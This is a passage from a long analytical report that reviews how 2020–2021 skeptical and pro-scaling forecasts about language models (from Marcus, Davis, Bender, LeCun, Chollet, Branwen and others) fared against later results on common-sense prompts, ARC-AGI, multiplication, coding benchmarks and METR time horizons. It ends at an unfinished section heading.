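GPT-4 was a clearer improvement. In March 2023 a LessWrong user gave it the 15 prompts that Alexander had quoted, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it answered all of them correctly. That is impressive, but the 15 are nine old GPT-2 prompts plus six of the roughly 80 written for GPT-3. A February 2025 post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, inaccurately describes them as a new list of problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve. The post's complaint about Marcus's newest list, which included a table of US states with some missing, is fairer. Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, while OpenAI's o1, a model trained to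 reason at length before answering, made none of the mistakes he had found.

Newer versions did not always do better. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) gave three generations of GPT the same reasoning problems and found that GPT-3.5 produced fewer correct answers than GPT-3. GPT-4 showed more common sense than GPT-3 overall, but it also committed human fallacies more often.

Nobody seems to have published a re-run of the full 2020 set on GPT-4 or any later model. Davis did keep testing one group of its questions, about an astronaut on the Moon who looks toward Earth during an eclipse. On the far side, the Moon always blocks the view of Earth. Summers-Stay ran four versions at both settings in 2020, and GPT-3 failed all eight times. The 2022 version failed all four. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave multiple-choice versions to an early release of o1,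 which was right about astronauts on the near side but gave the same answers for the far side, where they are wrong.

### Patched answers and fresh questions

Like benchmark questions, published prompts can leak into training data. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022, and a commenter on the GPT-4 post strongly suspected that OpenAI had included his examples on purpose. The survey *GPTEval* (2023) describes a similar objection that Marcus and Davis made that year to a study whose test material was already in the training data.

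Another commenter on the GPT-4 post pointed out a problem with the simpler form of this idea. The articles that reprint Marcus's prompts also reprint GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that merely copied what it had read would repeat the mistakes. Copying could explain the improvement only if the training data also included correct answers, and outsiders can't check that because OpenAI keeps the data secret.

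This kind of suspicion has been wrong at least once. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith noticed that GPT-3 was giving sensible answers to questions it had got wrong in January, and that some of the answers had improved overnight. He concluded that OpenAI's contractors were correcting its answers by hand. OpenAI denied this, and Smith withdrew the accusation. The contractors had helped create training data for InstructGPT, and random sampling can make a model fail a question one day and answer it correctly the next. The eclipse questions are also evidence that OpenAI did not systematically patch its critics' examples, because o1 got half of them wrong after they had been public for four years.

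The better check is to ask new questions of the same kind. Alexander tried a similar prompt beside each of Marcus's GPT-2 examples and found no sign of patching. The LessWrong user reworded a couple of the 15 for GPT-4, which did just as well. But *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) shows that GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of a list changes significantly with the kind of numbers in the list, which should make no difference to someone who knows what a median is. A model may therefore pass or fail a single reworded prompt because of its wording, so a trustworthy test needs dozens of new questions.

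### The bet on GPT-4

Alexander used his re-test to argue that particular failures are poor evidence of a permanent limit, because they keep disappearing as models get larger. He described a cycle in which a company releases a model, somebody (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at trivial tasks and attributes this to a lack of true intelligence, and a bigger model does those tasks within a year or two. He didn't claim to have shown that GPT had true intelligence.

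Marcus answered in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that his argument had never been about particular strings of words. He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he said they were still weak at physical, social and biological reasoning in general, and that he and Davis could still easily make them fail because they had no working picture of the world. He proposed combining them with symbolic systems. When researchers reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved GPT-3's reasoning, Davis found a failure on his first try. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 reasoned that it would take nine months.

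Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. The bet applied only if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

The offer dates from 2022, so it falls outside the 2020 and 2021 record, but Marcus would almost certainly have won. In August 2023, Arkoudas (2023) used 21 new problems in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* to argue for deep skepticism about GPT-4's reasoning, but called its improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive. The same month, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), which used 105 original science and mathematics problems at high-school and college level. Even with a tool for writing and running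 programs, GPT-4 got only 53 completely right.

Winning would have proved little, however, because "lots" is not a specific number and a clever examiner can find lots of failures in people too. Alexander gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child lacked a model of the world. Marcus expected GPT-4 to make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and thought it might take three paragraphs to make it fail instead of one.

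Each of them had accepted the other's narrow claim, but they still disagreed about whether the failure rate on new questions would keep falling to a human level. Settling that requires a count of successes as well as a list of failures, and Davis's later work includes one. Thirteen months after the GPT-4 test, he gave the 105 problems to o1-preview. It got about 90 right, which left about 15 failures, down from 52. The problems had been online for a year, but Davis doubted that this mattered much. He compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and Wikipedia, and found that most of its remaining errors involved spatial reasoning.

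These results support the trend Alexander predicted in *AI Size Solves Flubs*, but size is a doubtful explanation for o1, whose main novelty was long reasoning before each answer. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, from January 2025, Marcus and Davis acknowledge that newer models no longer make GPT-3's specific mistakes, but maintain that new examples "keep rolling in". In 2022, Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and might, for example, beat a ten-year-old.

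### What would GPT-4 be incapable of?

In 2021 some LessWrong users predicted what the next model would be unable to do, which Marcus and Davis had not done. In the thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, one participant defined GPT-4 as a successor to GPT-3 with at least ten times the parameters, released by OpenAI with "GPT" in its name before the end of 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 ten weeks after that deadline and never published its size. No model strictly meets the definition, so the verdicts here apply to the model OpenAI called GPT-4.

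In the table, "met" means the AI failed the task. The last column shows whether the prediction would still have been right about the best systems at the end of 2025.

| Predicted failure | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best systems, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 5- and 6-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy | Met | Missed if they may run code; otherwise unsettled |
| Making a legal move in each of 1,000 random chess games | Probably met | Missed if they may run code; otherwise unsettled |
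| Playing Go better than AlphaGo Zero | Met | Met |
| Answering over half the questions in a school science textbook | Missed | Missed |
| Writing better software tests than an existing tool | Unsettled | Probably missed |
| Making tea by directing a robot | Met | Met |

**Multiplication.** *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) tested GPT-4 on a hundred problems for each combination of number lengths. GPT-4 got 60% right for two three-digit numbers, 6% for two four-digit numbers and none for two five-digit numbers. Explaining the method in the prompt helped a little. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, Bob (2023) explained it as one might to a child, and GPT-4 could then multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones.

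Long products are hard for a language model because it writes the leading digit first, but that digit depends on carries from all the digits to its right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model could get around this by rounding, such as by treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400. That gives the first digit but not the middle ones. GPT-4's errors fit this account. *Can We Count on LLMs?* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 got almost every four-digit problem wrong, but almost always got the first two and last two digits right.

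One participant in the 2021 thread estimated how large a model would have to be to master five-digit multiplication. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters had raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit multiplication from about 10% to about 30%. The participant assumed that every such step would triple accuracy, and that a model that had mastered two-digit problems would get about 10% on five-digit ones. A model would then master two-digit multiplication after one more step and five-digit multiplication after another two. Three such steps would multiply GPT-3's parameters by about 2,400, to roughly 400 trillion.

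This estimate was far higher than multiplication requires. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* reports 99.9% accuracy from a tiny transformer adjusted for the task, and a system that can write programs needs only one line of code. Another participant had already noted that developers could easily generate correct multiplications to train on. Like the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters for the MATH test, this one was based on the assumption that only model size would change.

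The forecast remains open for general models that must answer without writing out any steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested models this way on four-digit multiplication. A 2026 model with 397 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the estimate, got 90.6% right after seeing ten examples, but five-digit multiplication is harder.

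**Chess and Go.** The chess forecast used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 2.8 million games still made illegal moves about 10% of the time. If model size grew by the same factor from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as from GPT-2 to GPT-3, GPT-4's loss would be about half of GPT-2's. The forecaster assumed that the rate of illegal moves would also halve, to 5%, which would make a thousand legal moves in a row practically impossible. Nobody appears to have run this exact test on GPT-4, but one illegal move in a thousand would confirm the prediction. A system that can run code can use a chess program to list the legal moves.

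One participant predicted that larger language models would fail to play Go as well as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, which learned from millions of games against itself. The participant argued that the whole internet contains too little Go for a text model to catch up. This was a safe prediction, and no general language model was playing at that level by the end of 2025. Another participant was 95% sure that GPT-4 would lose most of its games even to an average Go program.

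**Textbook questions.** One participant predicted that GPT-4 would get at least half the exercises in a school science textbook wrong, even after reading the rest of the book. An example from a fifth-grade book asks whether you would weigh the same on the Sun as on Earth, and why. The participant expected GPT-4 to score 1% on questions that require combining ideas instead of recalling them, and was willing to bet that it would score less than 10%.

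OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody can check whether it included such exercises, but the forecast was so low that this hardly matters. GPT-4 correctly answered nearly all of the harder AI2 ARC science questions, though those are multiple-choice. In the hardest group of Davis and Aaronson's new problems, many of them at college level, it got 10 of 32 right with the help of code.

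**Software tests.** A programmer in the thread had tried and failed to get GPT-3 to write better tests than Hypothesis Ghostwriter, a tool that generates tests for Python code. GPT-3's attempts used the right vocabulary, but another participant called them word salad. The programmer expected GPT-4 to be much better but still worse than Ghostwriter, unless somebody fine-tuned it for the task. Without a direct comparison on those terms, the prediction about GPT-4 remains unresolved. By the end of 2025, coding agents were routinely writing tests, running them and revising their code in response, which Ghostwriter could not do.

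**Tea.** The last task was to make a cup of tea in a kitchen by sending motor commands to a robot and receiving its camera images, translated into text if necessary. Neither GPT-4 nor any later general language model is known to have done this by the end of 2025.

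## Arguments that scaling could not reach understanding

Marcus and Davis collected failures on individual prompts, while other skeptics argued from premises about what a network of any size could learn from text. Branwen complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that eminent experts "do not learn from any falsified predictions". That complaint applies only where a skeptic's premises led to a falsifiable prediction, and the best-known arguments did lead to some.

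### The octopus

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). In the paper's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

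The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a homemade coconut catapult, the octopus can send the kind of praise B used to send, and A will take it as sincere. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that a speaker wants to convey. In their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A language model's training text contains only expressions, so they conclude that no amount of it can reveal the intents.

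No test score counts for or against this conclusion. Even if the octopus gave excellent advice about the bear, Bender and Koller could still answer that A had supplied the meaning, as in the catapult example. They also limited their claim to models trained on form alone. By their account, a model trained on computer programs together with unit tests, which state what a program should return, would have some access to what the programs mean. GPT-4 accepted images, and people had rated its answers during training, so the claim does not strictly cover it or most later chatbots.

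Bender and Koller made claims about tasks that can be checked. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and a plea for help from someone who has two sticks and is facing a bear, and it failed at both. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. That forecast covers models of every size, and it was wrong. About six weeks before they presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which got every two-digit addition problem in its test right when given a few examples in its prompt. Any leading chatbot of 2025 could also give sensible advice about the bear.

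The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas GPT-3's training text included many explanations of bears, sticks and arithmetic. Text records how the things people talk about relate to one another, and a model can use those relations without ever encountering the things. Whether that counts as understanding depends on the definition. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the dispute, traces it to a Twitter discussion in 2018 and mentions "sometimes outright confusion" about the claim. Some of that confusion comes from the octopus paper itself, because a reader who accepts its definition of meaning may wrongly suppose that failure at ordinary tasks follows from it.

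Bender has continued to make the philosophical argument, which the arithmetic result did not affect. In 2023 she replaced the octopus with a person in the National Library of Thailand who knows no Thai and has only Thai books without pictures, and asked how that person could ever learn what the words mean.

### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, objected to training neural networks on text, though not to neural networks themselves. In October 2020, he called GPT-3 entertaining and "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help" (The Next Web, 2020). He compared trying to build intelligent machines by enlarging language models to building high-altitude airplanes to reach the moon. The builders might set altitude records, he said, but reaching the moon "will require a completely different approach."

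LeCun's comparison can't be scored. He predicted that language models would break records and still fall short, so every record fits his prediction, and he did not say how anyone would recognize success.

The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* describes LeCun's later, clearer account of his premises. In his view, the limits are not technical but come from language itself, which he thinks carries only a small part of what people know. In a January 2022 podcast, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. This was his most concrete forecast, and it had failed by 2023, when OpenAI's chatbots answered the question correctly. However, he made it too late for it to count among the predictions of 2020 and 2021.

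Two years later, LeCun quantified the argument in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A large model's training text was about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much. The comparison treats all bytes as equally informative, though one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. Another difficulty, which Marcus had already noted in 2020, is that blind children develop rich models of the world and learn language without any visual input.

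LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making an answer wrong, and the model can't recover, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability shrinks exponentially with n, so long answers should almost always be wrong.

Results from OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, can be used to test the formula. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles with six attempts at each, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. If just one token in 10,000 were a fatal error, only 0.4% of attempts would contain no fatal error, and even with six tries o3 would have a sound attempt at about 2% of the puzzles. It solved 76%. The formula is correct, but the argument wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from its mistakes.

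LeCun has not changed his position either. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build world models, systems that learn to predict how physical situations develop. His predictions have held up better for robots than for text, as the tea-making forecast suggests.

### Marcus's case for hybrids

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), published in February 2020, three months before GPT-3, argued that the problem lay in the network itself. Its simplest example is a small neural network of a standard type, trained to copy binary numbers, so that 0010 gives 0010. All the training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. The network learns to copy even numbers it has never seen. People see at once that the rule is to copy every digit, but the network returns 1110 when given 1111, because nothing in its training required the last output to be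 anything but 0.

A computer program gets this right because it works with variables. An instruction to return x applies to any value of x, including values the program has never processed. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation and considers it the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. Symbol manipulation can't learn by itself, but networks learn very well, so he wanted hybrids of the two. He also wanted large stores of explicit knowledge, some of it causal, along with reasoning and internal models that track objects and people. Without such models, he wrote, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2", right in some cases and unpredictably wrong in similar ones.

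In the essay, Marcus predicted that "within a few years" many people would wonder why deep learning researchers had tried for so long to do without symbols. This prediction can't be scored because "many people" doesn't set a threshold. The copying example is now a poor guide to large models. A small network trained from scratch still fails it, but a pretrained language model given the same pairs in its prompt has been trained on copying in countless other settings and can usually continue with odd numbers.

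Two years later Marcus restated the case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an article in *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured how well models predicted text, not how well they understood it. He cited early signs that larger models were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His best evidence for combining deep learning with symbolic methods was a 2021 competition at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program scored about three times as high as the best deep learning entry. The article falls outside the 2020 and 2021 record, and its claim of a "wall" was too vague to test precisely. But GPT-4 came out a year later and did much better on most of the tests where progress had supposedly stalled. Marcus was right about the more modest point that a falling loss need not bring every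 desired ability.

Whether Marcus's forecast of hybrids came true depends on what counts as a hybrid. His definition in 2020 was broad. It included Google Search, which combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, in which networks judge positions while a conventional search tree tracks possible moves. By that standard, a chatbot that writes a Python program and runs it is a hybrid, because an interpreter performs the operations on variables. So is a network that proposes proofs for a proof checker to check, which is how Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system worked. Developers had made code execution routine by the end of 2025, and on this part of the argument Marcus was more right than proponents who expected a neural network to do everything alone.

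He was less right that such machinery is necessary, since OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model used no tools. The leading systems also do not rely on the stores of explicit knowledge he asked for. They acquired most of their knowledge from text, as proponents had predicted.

A harder case came in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, kept notes in a shorthand it had made up while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. It wrote one sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and used symbolic models of a world, but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

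This only partly vindicates Marcus. In 2020 he allowed for networks that manipulate symbols internally as well as for hybrids with separate parts, so a network that learns to use symbols fits both his view and the one he was arguing against. Proponents of scaling never denied that reasoning might need symbols, but they expected a large enough network to learn to use them in training without anyone building that ability in. Astra's notes can't show which side was right about that unless OpenAI reveals more about how it made the model.

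Another of Marcus's 2020 arguments is still open. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had claimed that general methods with more computation always beat built-in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples were closed problems, such as games and speech recognition, while everyday reasoning is open-ended. In 2026 he again expected the new models to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

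### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, turned his argument into a test, so it is the easiest of the four to follow over time. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A developer can get a high score on almost any fixed task with enough practice data, so Chollet wanted tasks that nobody could have practiced. He called his collection of them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1.

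Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids and one more input grid. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, apply it to the last input and get every cell right. In one public puzzle, the inputs show green lines on a black background. Some of the lines form closed loops, and in the outputs the black cells inside those loops are yellow. The loops vary in shape and number, so remembering where the yellow cells were doesn't help, but a person who recognizes the idea of "inside" can solve the puzzle in a few seconds.

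Chollet thought a pretrained model stores millions of small programs learned from human text and responds to a prompt by running the one that matches it best. He expected such a model to fail on ARC because a new puzzle requires a new combination of programs, which the model cannot make. On this view, a larger model would store more programs but still be unable to combine them. He wrote in 2019 that no existing technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test. He set no date or model size, so this report gives the claim no formal verdict, but later models' scores are still relevant evidence. The scores for the 2026 models come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

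| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | | |
| o3, preview version | December 2024 | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the compute | | |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 10% | | |
| o3, released version | April 2025 | 53% | 3% | |
| Poetiq's refinement system | December 2025 | | 54% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
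| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

GPT-3 scored zero partly because it could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A single grid can have 900 cells, so the larger puzzles did not fit. GPT-4.5 could take in all of the puzzles, yet The Decoder reports that it scored only about 10%. Simple programs that tried combinations of grid operations had scored higher years before.

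OpenAI's o3 then scored much higher than earlier models. OpenAI had trained the preview version on three quarters of the public training puzzles, but the 100 scored puzzles were not public. o3 cost about $26 a puzzle at the cheaper setting and about $4,560 at the expensive one, compared with roughly $5 for a person. Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, called the result a genuine breakthrough. He also thought it confirmed his argument: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program in ordinary language, until it found one that worked. OpenAI had not said how o3 worked, and one of its researchers described the series as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

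Six months earlier, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had shown that an ordinary pretrained model could solve more puzzles than its score suggested. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. This method solved half of a public set of puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly solved about one in twenty of the official set. The model could evidently produce the right new combination some of the time, contrary to the strict version of Chollet's view, but it needed an outside check to identify the correct attempt.

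### The harder versions

Chollet had already announced a successor, ARC-AGI-2, and thought from early tests that o3 might score below 30% on it even with a lot of compute. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and more involved rules. The released o3 scored 3%, which is consistent with his forecast but doesn't quite test it, because OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview.

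Human scores on these tests depend on whose results are counted. For ARC-AGI-1, the human scores of 97% and 98% come from two people, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while a New York University study found that a broader group averaged about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so humans as a group score 100%, but the average person in the trials got 66%, one of the test's organizers told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel*. The best verified ARC-AGI-2 result in early December 2025 was 54%, by a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines a language model's answers, according to IntuitionLabs. At the scoring date, AI had passed the average person on the first test and was approaching that level on the second, which it went well beyond in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that even in the annual competition,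 where entries must run offline on modest hardware, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees only a grid and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. The best model scored 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

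In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one.

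The adapted score is a legitimate measure of what a customer can get from the model. Chollet told The Decoder that general settings open to every user were fair, but setups "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were not allowed. The standard score more narrowly measures how well the model does when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should pass under those conditions too, and 70.3% leaves room for improvement.

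Other results show how much a model's score can depend on the software around it. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this method and 95% with it, although the 95% comes from rerunning the weaker games and keeping the better score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87% on ARC-AGI-2 using agents that write and test programs in a similar way. Its language model has 176 billion parameters before compression, almost exactly as many as GPT-3.

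Purely symbolic methods are still far behind. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program without a neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural winner of the 2025 competition, it reached 32% on the competition's leaderboard. This is the kind of hybrid Marcus favors, but a language model that writes its own programs does far better.

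The scores support Chollet's view of pretraining alone. With 200 times more compute, GPT models went from zero to about 10% on puzzles that most people find manageable, and no developer has published a high score from a model that was only pretrained and answered directly. These results cover only the sizes developers have tried, so they don't rule out a rise at some larger size, and GPT-4.5 is a single data point. Chollet (2025) went a little further in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, saying that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

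The scores support the opposite conclusion for AI systems in general. Systems built around pretrained language models learned to handle puzzles and games that their developers had not seen, which many readers of the 2020 arguments would have thought impossible without a fundamentally new approach. ARC Prize does not regard this as AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. In 2024 Chollet had proposed another criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. AGI had not arrived by that criterion in 2026, but each new test stayed hard for AI for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months in the adapted setup, about half as long as Chollet had expected.

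## What deployed systems could and could not do by the end of 2025

Proponents of scaling also expected abilities that people would use outside tests such as ARC-AGI. Branwen included most of them in one question in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, asking whether people would soon be discussing, as nothing special, a transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video, photographs, scanned documents and robotics recordings. The transformer would be the core of an agent that learned from rewards, planned ahead and worked on "thousands of tasks (such as coding) simultaneously".

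Branwen's 2025 answer, "Roughly, yes", is right about the training data and the coding. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which probably used over 100 times GPT-3's compute and was trained on text, images, audio and video together. By early 2025 several developers were using reinforcement learning on large sets of mathematics and programming problems. But nobody has published a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters. The planning was also supposed to resemble that of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns how a game works and then searches through possible moves, and no leading developer has described its main language model that way. If the question is read as a forecast about models with 100 times GPT-3's compute, the forecast was partly met.

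### The follow-up of May 2022

Two years later, Branwen made predictions for May 2024 in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. They came too late to count among the predictions of 2020 and 2021, but they specify abilities that the first essay left vague. Branwen added notes on some of them in 2025.

| Prediction made in May 2022 | Branwen's later note | Outcome by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video is the next medium "that will fall" | None | Partly met: short clips only |
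| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and got sued | Met |
| No dense model will have more parameters than PaLM | None | Met, going by published sizes |
| The largest companies will keep their models away from ordinary users | "The most important wrong prediction" | Missed |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial inputs | "Not yet proven" | Missed |
| Continual learning will come naturally with online training | Supported by research, not yet in use | Missed |
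| Neural networks will take over the analysis of tabular data | "Largely true" | Not scorable |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | None | Missed, going by paid rides |

Branwen had expected fear of bad publicity to keep Google and its peers using their models only behind the scenes, for instance to rank search results. But ChatGPT's success in late 2022 panicked them into releasing their own chatbots. In the 2025 note, Branwen doesn't feel bad about this error, because nobody at OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient website would become.

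The notes on robustness and continual learning are more lenient than the scoring rules, under which a prediction for 2024 that is "not yet proven" in 2025 has failed. Branwen did allow for delays, ending the essay by saying that most of what its readers were imagining would happen within 10 to 20 years, and that most would not happen within two.

### Writing software

In 2020 Branwen was impressed that GPT-3 could write JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked. The question about future agents mentioned coding but set no standard for it. A reasonable standard is whether a model can fix real faults in other people's programs. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 small problems that users of Python projects had reported on GitHub. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 55% in late 2024 to 80.9% at the end of 2025. By that standard, models met the coding part in 2024, when they first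 solved more than half of the problems.

Models also did well on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems such as fine-tuning GPT-2. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI warns against concluding that AI could therefore do AI research. The problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research often involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

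The most quoted forecast about coding was too bold. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review by Jessica Taylor, grades this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. The grade therefore rests on a judgment about what matters. An assistant can produce most of the lines in a program while a person still decides what to build and finds the mistakes.

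### Images, sound and video

Sutskever's forecast that models would draw and edit pictures on request came true within days, and by the end of 2025 the leading chatbots could also interpret photographs and hold spoken conversations. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, made short video clips with matching speech. By December 2023, Gemini had met Branwen's expectation that one model would handle many media.

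Longer films remained out of reach. At the start of 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year a one-paragraph prompt would produce a four-minute video with two characters, a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual errors. By mid-August several startups were advertising such videos, but the best examples its author could find showed simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. The author still expected the forecast to come true by December.

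### Long tasks

Hardly anyone in 2020 or 2021 predicted how long a task an AI would be able to finish alone. Kokotajlo came closest, with his prediction of useful assistants in 2026. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, has since developed a way to measure task length. It times skilled people on a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

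In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates after expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228.

| Model | Released | First estimate (minutes) | January 2026 estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had published by the scoring date, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

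The time horizon grew about 91-fold in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fithian (2026) argues in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this figure overstates the progress. The paper's reanalysis of results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 came before the horizon reached 30 minutes.

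The horizon is also much shorter when a user needs better than even odds of success. At an 80% success rate, METR estimated it at 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although the OpenAI model had the shorter 50% horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes. Kokotajlo's assistants had arrived a year early for well-specified software work, but they were limited to tasks of about half an hour when the work had to come out right most of the time.

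### Research mathematics

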